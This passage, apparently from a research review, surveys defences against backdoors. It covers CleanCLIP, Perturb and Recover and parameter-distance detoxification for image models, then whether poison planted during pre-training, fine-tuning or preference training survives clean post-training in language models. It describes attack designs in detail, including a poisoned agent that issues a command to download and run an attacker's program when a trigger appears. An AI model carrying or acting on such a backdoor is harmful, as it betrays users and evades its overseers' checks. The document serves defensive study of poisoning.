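In the bottom row, removing the backdoor reduced the model's accuracy by 45%. Cleaning sometimes also reduced the accuracy of models trained with only the usual loss. When the team planted the backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP, which is far more accurate, cleaning reduced accuracy by 17% if the poisoning had used only the usual loss and by 33% if it had used both losses. With a vision transformer as the image encoder, the reductions were 30% and 41%.

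A real owner would probably get worse results than these figures, because Verma and colleagues used the trigger to pick the best checkpoint. This hardly mattered for models trained with only the usual loss, since the ASR fell steadily and stayed low, so the owner could use the last checkpoint. For the others, the best checkpoint appeared partway through the run. Further training could lower accuracy and raise the ASR again, and an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to stop.

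The team also tried doubling the clean data, training for 100 epochs, giving the added loss more weight, penalising large weights heavily, and shrinking the weights and adding noise before fine-tuning. None of these solved the problem, and neither did adding a third loss, which trained the image encoder to sort pictures into 1,000 groups. They conclude from this last failure that the backdoor is more strongly planted, and that using the same loss for pre-training and cleaning doesn't fully explain the trouble. But the failure of one different loss is weak evidence for this. A model that has already trained on the self-supervised task may have little left to learn from it, so CleanCLIP would change the model less. Wu and colleagues explained some failures of plain fine-tuning similarly.

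Verma and colleagues advise developers to pre-train with the usual loss alone and accept slightly lower accuracy. Someone who downloads a finished model can't choose the loss, but can check which one its publisher used.

CleanCLIP also depends on the fine-tuning data containing no poisoned pairs. When five poisoned pairs remained among the 100,000, the ordinary models kept an ASR of about 30–50% at their original accuracy. The model that had used both losses on six million pairs lost about 80% of its accuracy before its ASR fell to 5%.

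### Triggers unlike the distortions

In these experiments, CleanCLIP was worse at removing a patch trigger than a faint overlay. Plain fine-tuning of small classifiers was usually worse at removing the overlay. One reason may be that "overlay" meant random noise in the CLIP experiments and often a faint picture in the others. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, suspected that CleanCLIP relies on the trigger resembling the distortions it applies to images. Some of those distortions look somewhat like random noise, so training on them would teach the encoder to ignore noise, including a noise trigger, but a trigger with a regular structure should survive.

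They tested this on OpenAI's CLIP, which they had fine-tuned on about 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned. CleanCLIP reduced the ASR of a noise patch from 99.2% to 14.5%, but the ASR was still 62.3% for a striped patch of the same kind and 42.4% for a text watermark. They then added stripes to the distortions and cleaned a model whose trigger was faint stripes over the whole image. This reduced the ASR to 0.1%, compared with 61.8% without the added stripes. For the text watermark, adding stripes lowered the ASR only from 42.4% to 34.6%. These results fit the idea that training works quickly on examples containing something close to the trigger, but adding such distortions helps only an owner who can guess what the trigger looks like.

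Singh and colleagues go further and argue that CleanCLIP's added loss plays no part in cleaning the model. Against the striped patch, they raised the loss's weight as high as 1,000 and the ASR stayed about the same. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00003 cut the ASR from 62.3% to 16.8%, and accuracy fell from 53.0% to 49.8%. These results support their claim for that trigger, but it seems too strong as a general claim. With the same training data, Bansal and colleagues had an ASR of 99.8% without the added loss and 10.46% with it. The experiment with added stripes also shows that the loss can remove a backdoor once the distortions cover the trigger.

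### Perturb and Recover

Singh and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. It pushes the model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned model, on the assumption that a large enough change will break the backdoor, while CLIP's usual loss restores ordinary performance. Let $\phi(x)$ be the current embedding of a clean image and $\phi_P(x)$ the one the poisoned model gave it. The average squared distance over a batch $B$ is

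$$S_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_P(x)\rVert^2$$

and $S_{\text{text}}$ is the same for captions. Perturb and Recover, or PAR, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{image}}\le m]\,S_{\text{image}}+\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{text}}\le m]\,S_{\text{text}}\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each push therefore stops once the distance passes the threshold $m$ and resumes if the embeddings drift back.

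PAR uses $m = 2.15$. All embeddings have length 1, so a squared distance of 2 means the old and new embeddings are at right angles. PAR moves them slightly further apart than that, which is a drastic change. CLIP can still work afterwards because its results depend only on how image and caption embeddings lie relative to each other.

For the same reason, the loss can't guarantee that fine-tuning removes the backdoor. If both encoders rotated all their embeddings in the same way, every embedding would be far from its old position, but the similarities would be unchanged, including those between triggered images and the attacker's caption. The evidence for PAR therefore has to come from experiments. The table gives ASRs for zero-shot classification with a ResNet-50 image encoder, after cleaning with 250,000 pairs.

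| Trigger | Before | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Faint noise | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Faint triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Text watermark | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| Patch optimised against the model | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% |

The two methods left the model with almost the same accuracy, because the team chose $m$ to match CleanCLIP's accuracy on the striped patch. PAR is better in every row, but at this setting it hardly counts as a cure for the striped patch. A higher threshold completely removed that backdoor from this model but lowered its accuracy somewhat further. On a vision transformer, raising the threshold to 2.3 only lowered the ASR from 50.1% to 40.6%.

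Some of PAR's advantage comes from its learning-rate schedule, which starts higher than CleanCLIP's. With CleanCLIP's schedule, PAR's ASR was 51.5% for the striped patch and 25.4% for faint stripes. Both rates are still lower than CleanCLIP's, but PAR needed its own schedule to remove the faint-stripe backdoor almost completely rather than only weaken it.

A model can also pass one test and fail another. After PAR, the vision transformer labelled only 15.9% of photographs with faint triangles as bananas. But when Singh and colleagues used the same model to retrieve captions for triggered photographs, a banana caption appeared in the top five results 91.5% of the time. Appearing in the top five is easier than coming first, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Even so, a classification test isn't enough to check a CLIP model that will be used for search.

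PAR still reduced the attack success rate for faint stripes to 10.7% when 50 of the 250,000 images in the cleaning data were poisoned. Verma and colleagues tested CleanCLIP with a smaller share of poisoned data but a different trigger, so these results don't establish that PAR tolerates poisoned cleaning data better than CleanCLIP does.

### Cleaning with synthetic pairs

It is hard to collect 250,000 image-caption pairs and be sure that none is poisoned, so Singh and colleagues tried pairs from SynthCLIP, a dataset whose images come from a text-to-image model. They used the vision transformer, whose zero-shot accuracy was a little under 60% before cleaning.

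| Trigger | Cleaning data | ASR | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | 250,000 real pairs | 50.1% | 54.4% |
| Striped patch | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| Striped patch | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 3.7% | 48.0% |
| Text watermark | 250,000 real pairs | 37.3% | 56.1% |
| Text watermark | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 5.9% | 49.5% |
| Text watermark | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 5.2% | 49.3% |

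Fine-tuning on synthetic pairs removed more of the backdoor than fine-tuning on real pairs, but it also lowered accuracy more. Singh and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the difference between synthetic images and the real ones in CLIP's pre-training data. The same difference may explain the better cleaning, since training on unfamiliar data changes the network more. Caption retrieval on ordinary photographs didn't decline in the same way, and with 250,000 synthetic pairs it was slightly better than with real ones, perhaps because the synthetic captions describe their images more accurately. For someone who uses CLIP mainly for search, synthetic data may be the better choice even if real data is available.

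### Moving the parameters instead

PAR moves a model's embeddings away from the poisoned ones. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* does something similar with the parameters of image classifiers. Its starting point is the region of low backdoor loss in which plain fine-tuning often gets stuck. To study that region, the researchers drew a straight line from the poisoned parameters $\theta_0$ through the fine-tuned ones $\theta_1$ and continued it the same distance beyond:

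$$\theta_t=\theta_0+t(\theta_1-\theta_0),\qquad 0\le t\le 2$$

Between $t=0$ and $t=1$, the clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every trigger except the patch, so the other three attacks still worked. Beyond $t=1$, the backdoor loss rose sharply while the clean loss barely changed. Fine-tuning had moved the model in a useful direction, but not far enough.

This is not easy to reconcile with the paper's own benchmark, in which plain fine-tuning was fairly effective against two of those three triggers. It reduced the ASR from 89.73% to 17.1% for a warp and from 98.26% to 1.72% for a trigger that differs for each image. The two experiments used different amounts of clean data, and other settings may have differed too. The low-loss region explains some failures of fine-tuning, but how often a model gets stuck there seems to depend on the details of training.

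Distance-Driven Detoxification looks for parameters as far as possible from the poisoned ones, subject to a limit $\epsilon$ on the clean loss:

$$\max_\theta\; d(\theta,\theta_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta)\le\epsilon$$

Enforcing a strict limit is expensive in a large network, so in practice the method minimises

$$-\lVert\theta_s-\theta_{0,s}\rVert+\lambda\max\big(0,\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta)-\epsilon\big)$$

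with $\lambda=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. The distance covers only $\theta_s$, the weights of the network's linear layers, because pushing every parameter away would make the network overfit a small clean dataset. The method also keeps the overall size of those weights under control. Otherwise the network could gain distance just by scaling them up, which often leaves its decisions unchanged. Feature shift tuning, the method of Min and colleagues, similarly turns the final layer away from its old weights while fixing their length.

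Sharpness-aware fine-tuning is less direct. At each step it looks for the small change $\delta$ to the parameters that would raise the clean loss most, and trains the network to do well even after that change:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta+\delta)$$

A poisoned network's loss on clean data may already be close to zero, in which case plain fine-tuning alters the network very little. The loss after the worst small change can still be large, so fine-tuning to reduce that loss continues to alter the network.

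Other methods, including one in the table, first reconstruct patterns that could serve as triggers and then train the network to give the right answer despite them. The researchers tested all the methods on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned and gave each method 2,500 clean images.

| Method | ASR, patch | ASR, faint overlay | Average ASR, seven triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 95.03% | 99.92% | 96.91% |
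| Plain fine-tuning | 1.48% | 96.11% | 38.86% |
| Fine-pruning | 57.13% | 99.26% | 52.31% |
| Neural attention distillation | 2.14% | 97.69% | 37.20% |
| Training against reconstructed triggers | 1.33% | 1.57% | 1.04% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 2.28% | 11.61% | 3.91% |
| Distance-Driven Detoxification | 0.74% | 0.22% | 0.46% |

Distance-Driven Detoxification also worked at a poisoning rate of 1%, a rate at which Min and colleagues had found plain fine-tuning ineffective. The attack success rate was at most 1.28% for the three triggers tested. With 2,500 computer-generated images in place of real ones, it was at most 1.11%.

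An attacker who controls the training can prepare a model to resist this kind of cleaning by leaving its parameters in a flat region, where small changes hardly affect the loss. In the hardest such test, which used a faint overlay as the trigger, the attack success rate was 91.93% after sharpness-aware fine-tuning and 95.23% after the alternating learning rates of Sha and colleagues. Feature shift tuning reduced it to 12.64% and Distance-Driven Detoxification to 2.74%. Only these last two methods explicitly push weights away from their old values. This was only one kind of attack, though, and it was chosen by the team that designed the defence.

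### Prompts and directions

Prompt-based purification freezes both of CLIP's encoders and trains only a few extra input vectors, for instance to replace the words "a photo of a" in front of each class name. Because the original parameters don't change, this is less likely to damage CLIP's other abilities. But the encoders still contain the backdoor, so anyone who copies them without the new prompt, or goes back to ordinary captions, loses the protection.

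Direction removal makes a narrow edit inside the network. Suppose that a trigger works by pushing an internal vector $h$ along some direction $q$ of length 1. Replacing $h$ with

$$h'=h-(h\cdot q)\,q$$

removes everything that lies along $q$, so the trigger can no longer have an effect there. Anything useful that the network encoded in the same direction disappears too. If the trigger also acts along other directions, part of the backdoor remains. The owner has to find $q$ first, which is easy with examples of the trigger and much harder without them. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), from October, applies the idea to models that combine an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures.

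Singh and colleagues note that the backdoors they planted in CLIP don't simply carry over to such models, because these models keep the image encoder and discard the text encoder. Attackers can also design a backdoor for the image encoder alone, as in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*.

### Assumptions and costs

None of the fine-tuning methods requires the owner to know the trigger, but each works only if the backdoor has certain properties. The table lists these properties and the clean accuracy lost with each method. The classifier figures come from the CIFAR-10 benchmark above, and the CLIP figures come from the ResNet-50 tests by Singh and colleagues.

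| Method | What it relies on | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | The trigger uses neurons that clean images leave idle | 0.2 |
| Neural attention distillation | A few epochs of plain fine-tuning already weaken the backdoor | 1.1 |
| Training against reconstructed triggers | The search finds something close to the real trigger | 2.9 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | The poisoned parameters don't lie in a flat region | 0.5 |
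| Distance-Driven Detoxification | The backdoor fails once the linear layers have moved far enough | 0.9 |
| CleanCLIP | The trigger resembles the distortions, and pre-training used only the usual loss | 3.6–4.8 |
| PAR | The backdoor fails once the embeddings have moved far enough | 3.3–5.2 |

The classifier figures are averages over only four of the seven triggers. The models with the other three triggers became more accurate in every case but one, and some of those with one trigger gained more than five points. The exception was training against reconstructed triggers, which lowered the accuracy of the model with the warp trigger by 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues had traced such gains on the warp trigger to training that BackdoorBench had stopped too early, so including them would understate how much accuracy every method loses. Plain fine-tuning also lost 0.9 points on the four models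 included in the averages. By this measure, Distance-Driven Detoxification removed far more of the backdoors with no greater loss of accuracy.

The losses for CLIP are larger, mostly because of PAR itself rather than the removal of the backdoor. When Singh and colleagues ran PAR on an unpoisoned copy of CLIP, its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.3%. An owner who cleans a model as a precaution can expect to lose about five points even if there was nothing to remove. A second treatment lowered accuracy by about as much again. When the team poisoned a cleaned model again and repeated the treatment, its accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 53.5% after the first cleaning.

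PAR lowered accuracy even more on the largest encoder tested, from 73.5% to 65.8%, though it completely removed the striped-patch trigger. CleanCLIP left the same model with 68.7% accuracy and an attack success rate of 84.5%.

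## Cleaning a language model whose pre-training data was poisoned

The owner of a CLIP model has to decide to clean it, but a language model that will become an assistant gets a lot of further training anyway. If this post-training removed poison that came from web data, developers wouldn't need a separate cleaning step. That would help because the methods that search for an image trigger don't transfer easily to text. Reese and colleagues found that a detection technique for one kind of AI often fails on another, and they warn that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection infeasible for large language models.

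Post-training often has three stages:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers, written in the chat format that it will later use with people.
- In preference training, it learns to make the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one, often by a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).
- In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

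### Which planted behaviours survive

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether post-training removes poison introduced during pre-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of tokens poisoned. Each poisoned model learned one of four behaviours. The researchers then applied SFT and DPO, using clean data meant to make the models helpful and safe.

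| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain confidential instructions | Yes | Survived, most clearly in the larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product over another, or a false claim over a true one | No | Survived, as a consistent bias on new questions |

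The team counted a behaviour as having survived if the poisoned model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. For most of the attacks, they had only sample outputs from before post-training, because a freshly pre-trained model is hard to test in conversation. Their results therefore show that SFT and DPO did not remove all of the poison's effect, but not how much they removed.

The fourth behaviour is targeted poisoning, since it affects anyone who asks about the chosen subject. The team measured it by comparing the probabilities the model gave to two opposite answers, for example that HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson, or the reverse. They counted the attack as successful if the attacker's answer had the higher probability. This comparison can detect a bias before it is strong enough to show up in every conversation.

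Two things may explain why the third attack failed. The clean safety data paired harmful requests with safe answers, which contradicted the poison fairly directly, even without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. The models had trained on only 5% of the usual amount of data, and the largest averaged 51% on standard tests, compared with 63% for a fully trained model of the same size.

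The trigger still affected the model after post-training. When the researchers added it to a harmful request, the model often produced incoherent text, which the safety classifier didn't count as unsafe. An owner who measured only unsafe answers would conclude that post-training had removed the backdoor. Comparing answers with and without the trigger would reveal the remaining effect.

The team repeated the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or about a million tokens out of 100 billion.

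### More pre-training on clean text

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tested. They tested those models straight after pre-training, by measuring how improbable the text became when they added the trigger. They leave open whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training.

The team tested continued clean training on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, in which they had planted, in three different ways, the backdoor that switches from English to German. Attack success declined slowly, and the decline was hard to extrapolate because one version of the backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases to compare, the team declined to propose a rule.

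In a separate run, they introduced five batches of poisoned text near the end of Pythia's 143,000 training steps and then finished the training on clean text. The ASR fell roughly logarithmically, so after $n$ clean steps it was about

$$\mathrm{ASR}(n)\approx a-b\log_{10} n$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. On such a curve, the 900 steps from step 100 to step 1,000 remove only as many percentage points as the 90 steps before them. Removing as much again would take another 9,000. The run had only about 1,000 steps left, so nobody knows whether the curve would have continued. The learning rate was also at its lowest, which probably slowed the removal, as small learning rates did with image models.

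Clean training also made the backdoor harder to find. Immediately after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German even when given a string that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected these mistakes, but the real trigger still worked. A tester who tries a similar string therefore no longer sees anything odd.

### A poisoned model becomes an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced poisoned data from a web corpus to a working agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. The poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents, and was meant to teach the model to issue one fixed command that would download and run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

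All training after pre-training used clean data. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about using the command line. They then went through direct preference optimization on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

The team tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text and reached the agent in material attached to its task, such as a message or a log. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which is ordinary text that could easily appear in a user's own request.

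For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 new requests and sampled 32 answers to each. Their main measure is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contains the harmful command. They chose it because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, but this share is much higher than the chance that a single answer is harmful. The table shows both figures for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

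| Trigger | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | At least one of 32 answers | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary text | Single answer | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | At least one of 32 answers | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Single answer | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Models given the same training without the poison never produced the command, so each figure is due entirely to the poison. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on ordinary command-line tests either, and they were about as capable as the clean ones. For example, they chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean models.

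The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from differences in the requests. The ordinary-text trigger appeared in requests to set up a machine, and running a downloaded script is a fairly natural way to do that. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the team had excluded downloads and installations. The trigger-free controls also didn't include the same setup requests with a neutral path, so it isn't clear how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name.

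The backdoor also worked on paths that were not in the poison. After SFT, the ASR was 92.2% for the poison's paths and 92.0% for new ones, so an owner couldn't block the backdoor with a list of known triggers.

It may seem surprising that the last two stages made so little difference. DPO, however, was very gentle, with about 220 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, compared with about 11,000 steps at up to 0.00004 for SFT. Reinforcement learning has a different weakness. Leaving aside some smaller terms, its updates follow

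$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a training task from the set $D$, $y$ is the model's own answer, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that answer, and $A(x,y)$ is how much better it scored than the model's other attempts. Only answers that the model actually gives appear in this average. If no task contains the trigger, the model never tries the harmful command, and training has no occasion to penalise it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a backdoor can survive a long course of SFT, but says less about what stronger preference training, or reinforcement learning on a much wider range of tasks, would do.

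### A backdoor that appears after clean training

The attack had seemed much weaker immediately after pre-training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ASR rose from 0.4% at that point to 13.1% after SFT with the rare string, and from 30.2% to 92.0% with the ordinary text. Someone who looked only at these numbers might suspect that the SFT data was poisoned.

The unpoisoned models rule that out, since their ASR was zero after training on the same SFT data. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the test format. They presented every request in the agent's chat format, which was not in the pre-training data. SFT taught the model to answer in that format, so the association it had learned from the web text could then affect its answers.

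The 30.2% is also an average of three very different runs. The ASR before any SFT was 85.0% in one run and below 5% in the other two. The model usually seems to need to learn the chat format before the backdoor shows, but not always.

This matters to anyone who downloads a pre-trained model to build an assistant. They could test it with the trigger the attacker chose, see nothing unusual, fine-tune it on clean data, and end up with a working backdoor. This also makes the downloaded model a poor baseline for judging a cure. A better baseline is an unpoisoned model that has been through the same post-training, if one exists.

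### Poison stated as fact

All of these results come from models trained on poisoned documents that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact, in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also trained models on poisoned example dialogues in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer after all three stages of post-training, with the lowest and highest of three runs in brackets.

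| Trigger | Parameters | Stated as fact | Example dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.0% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 0.3% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 0.0% |

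They suggest that poisoned dialogues and poisoned statements teach the model different things. A dialogue teaches it a response to imitate, which training on clean conversations can easily replace with a better one. A statement teaches it something more like a belief about what a situation requires. Clean post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools but doesn't correct the false belief, so the model can still act on it in a format that the poison never used.

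Other work makes this plausible. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that training a model on synthetic documents often, though not always, gives it what they regard as genuine beliefs. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. More text about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while more text about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened but did not eliminate these effects. A general tendency differs from a fixed command, but in both cases descriptions of behaviour in the pre-training data influenced what the model did after post-training.

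This explanation is still a hypothesis. The models may never have learned the dialogue poison well enough to use it in an unfamiliar format, so Hu and colleagues don't show that SFT overwrote it. The two sets of documents also differed in other ways. And dialogue poison can survive, as the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues did.

Ordinary-looking text doesn't always last longer, either. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between pairs of companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, using questions and answers with and without speaker labels. After clean SFT, the unlabelled version had the largest effect in their two smallest models, but almost none of its effect remained in the two largest, which had 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. This suggests that removing the labels isn't what makes poison persist. It doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because the texts were still questions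 with answers, not statements of a rule.

If the hypothesis is right, training on more clean conversations of the usual kind won't do much to remove this sort of poison. The owner would have to correct the false statement itself, which requires some idea of what it was.

### Smaller doses

To plant half a million poisoned documents entirely through web comments, an attacker would have to comment on nearly 400 million pages, at the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated. Hu and colleagues therefore tested lower poisoning rates on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, using a single training run for each lower rate.

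| Poisoning rate | Documents | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The first row comes from the most successful of the three runs at the full dose, which makes the drop look steeper than the average would. At the lowest dose, the final agent gave at least one harmful answer to 1.4% of the requests, and about 0.07% of its individual answers were harmful. It gave no harmful answers without the trigger, so some of the backdoor seems to have survived, though it was very weak. The increase from 0.8% to 1.4% with a twentieth of the poison is most likely noise.

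Another set of single runs shows how noisy the results can be. With 50,000 documents each, the final ASR for the rare string was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The middle model did better at a quarter of the usual poisoning rate than all three models of its size did at the full rate. It had trained on less text in total, but that hardly explains so large a difference.

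With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. This is consistent with the finding of Souly and colleagues, who planted a simpler behaviour and measured it before post-training, but it shows that 250 isn't a general threshold. An owner who has found a few hundred suspicious documents can't tell whether they are enough to cause trouble without considering what the documents teach and what training came afterwards.

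### Larger models

For poison stated as fact, the average ASR after post-training rose with every increase in model size, from 13.1% to 92.7% with the ordinary-text trigger. All the models had seen the same amount of poisoned and clean text, so the amount of poison can't explain the trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rare associations better through post-training. The trend is convincing for the ordinary text, where the ranges of the three sizes barely overlap, but weaker for the rare string, where the lowest ASR among the largest model's runs was only slightly above the highest among the smallest model's.

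Graf and colleagues found the opposite with their company preferences. The figures below show how many percentage points more often a model with 0.1% of its tokens poisoned preferred the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did.

| Parameters | Before SFT | After clean SFT | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
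| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before SFT, the bias was about equally strong in models of every size, but the same SFT recipe removed more of it from the larger ones. The figures in the last two rows are rough estimates, because the test used only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies. At 1.3 billion parameters, the bias remaining after SFT was about the same whether the poisoning rate had been 0.1% or 0.001%.

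Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of model size only for the attack that made models repeat their prompts, which worked better on larger models. The three studies planted different behaviours, and Graf and colleagues also trained their larger models on more text, so the results may not conflict. A large model could find it easier to unlearn a preference that shows up in ordinary answers than a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of poison with the same training at several model sizes.

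Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but this is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters. Their experiment also left out the stage of training on high-quality text that many developers now add between pre-training and post-training. The planted behaviour was a fixed command that a model could memorise. It is still unknown whether a backdoor that has to adapt to the situation, for instance by adding a subtle flaw to whatever code the agent is editing, would survive equally well.

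### Training against the behaviour itself

One form of post-training did work well against poison from pre-training. Souly and colleagues took the Pythia models that answered in German after a trigger and fine-tuned them on 2,000 German questions with English answers. After 250 steps, the attack success rate was close to zero, whether or not the models had first had ordinary instruction training. Because the examples targeted the unwanted behaviour, the team had to know what the backdoor did, but not what triggered it.

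This training was a stand-in for safety training, with German answers in place of harmful ones. It also made the model less useful to German speakers, since it answers their questions in English. The training may also have taught the model to avoid German altogether, in which case the link to the trigger would remain but have no visible effect.

These examples worked, yet ordinary conversations don't remove a gibberish backdoor, even though every sensible answer is in effect an example of not writing gibberish. The likely reason is that a poisoned model already answers ordinary questions sensibly, so training on them changes little. But it tends to answer a German question in German even without the trigger, so training has a mistake to correct. The same reasoning would explain why safety training could overwrite the backdoor for harmful requests, which a freshly pre-trained model tends to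 answer anyway.

An owner worried about a particular kind of misbehaviour could therefore look for clean prompts that already tend to elicit it. For a command-line agent, these might be setup tasks where the easy solution is to run a script from an unknown source, paired with answers that complete the task safely. Nobody has tried this on Hu and colleagues' agents, whose post-training was not designed to counter the planted command.

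## Cleaning a language model poisoned during fine-tuning or preference training

Some poison from pre-training survives every later training stage. Poison in the fine-tuning data is followed by fewer stages, and poison in the last stage is followed by none unless the owner adds one. An owner who can't go back to an earlier checkpoint has to train further on clean data, which can remove almost all of the poison's effect, none of it, or something in between.

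### A backdoor that clean preference training removed

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the supervised fine-tuning stage of four open models (Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B). The dataset had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 paired a harmful request with a refusal. In some of these, the team added an ordinary-sounding phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a compliant answer. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) was enough to push the attack success rate above 90%. The models still refused almost all harmful requests that lacked the phrase.

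The team then trained the models on clean preference data about harmful requests, using either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model scores the answers. Both methods brought the ASR close to zero in all four models. The models given DPO had been trained on only about 22 poisoned examples, but the smallest model's ASR after clean DPO was 0% even with 180.

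DPO had hardly any effect on the command-line agents of Hu and colleagues. Their preference data didn't include the planted command, whereas the preference pairs here were about harmful requests, so training on them directly opposed the planted behaviour. The learning rate here was also five times as high. The result therefore suggests that DPO can work against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, but it is little evidence that DPO works against backdoors whose behaviour the preference data don't cover.

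The picture changed when the preference data also contained some poison. In the poisoned pairs, the request included the trigger and the preferred and rejected answers had swapped places. These are the results for the smallest model after DPO:

| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

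With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself, but in the larger models it restored the backdoor if the SFT data had also been poisoned. The smallest model resisted the attack even when 10% of the pairs were poisoned.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. The experiments above can't establish this because their preference data was itself partly poisoned, and the poisoned pairs could have preserved the backdoor before the clean ones removed it. In a more informative experiment, the team trained the two 8-billion-parameter models in three stages: poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then PPO with 5% of its pairs poisoned. This time the backdoor mostly did not return, which suggests that clean DPO had removed much of it. An owner who relies on preference training as a cure should be at least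 as careful about that data as about the SFT data.

### Backdoors that clean training weakened

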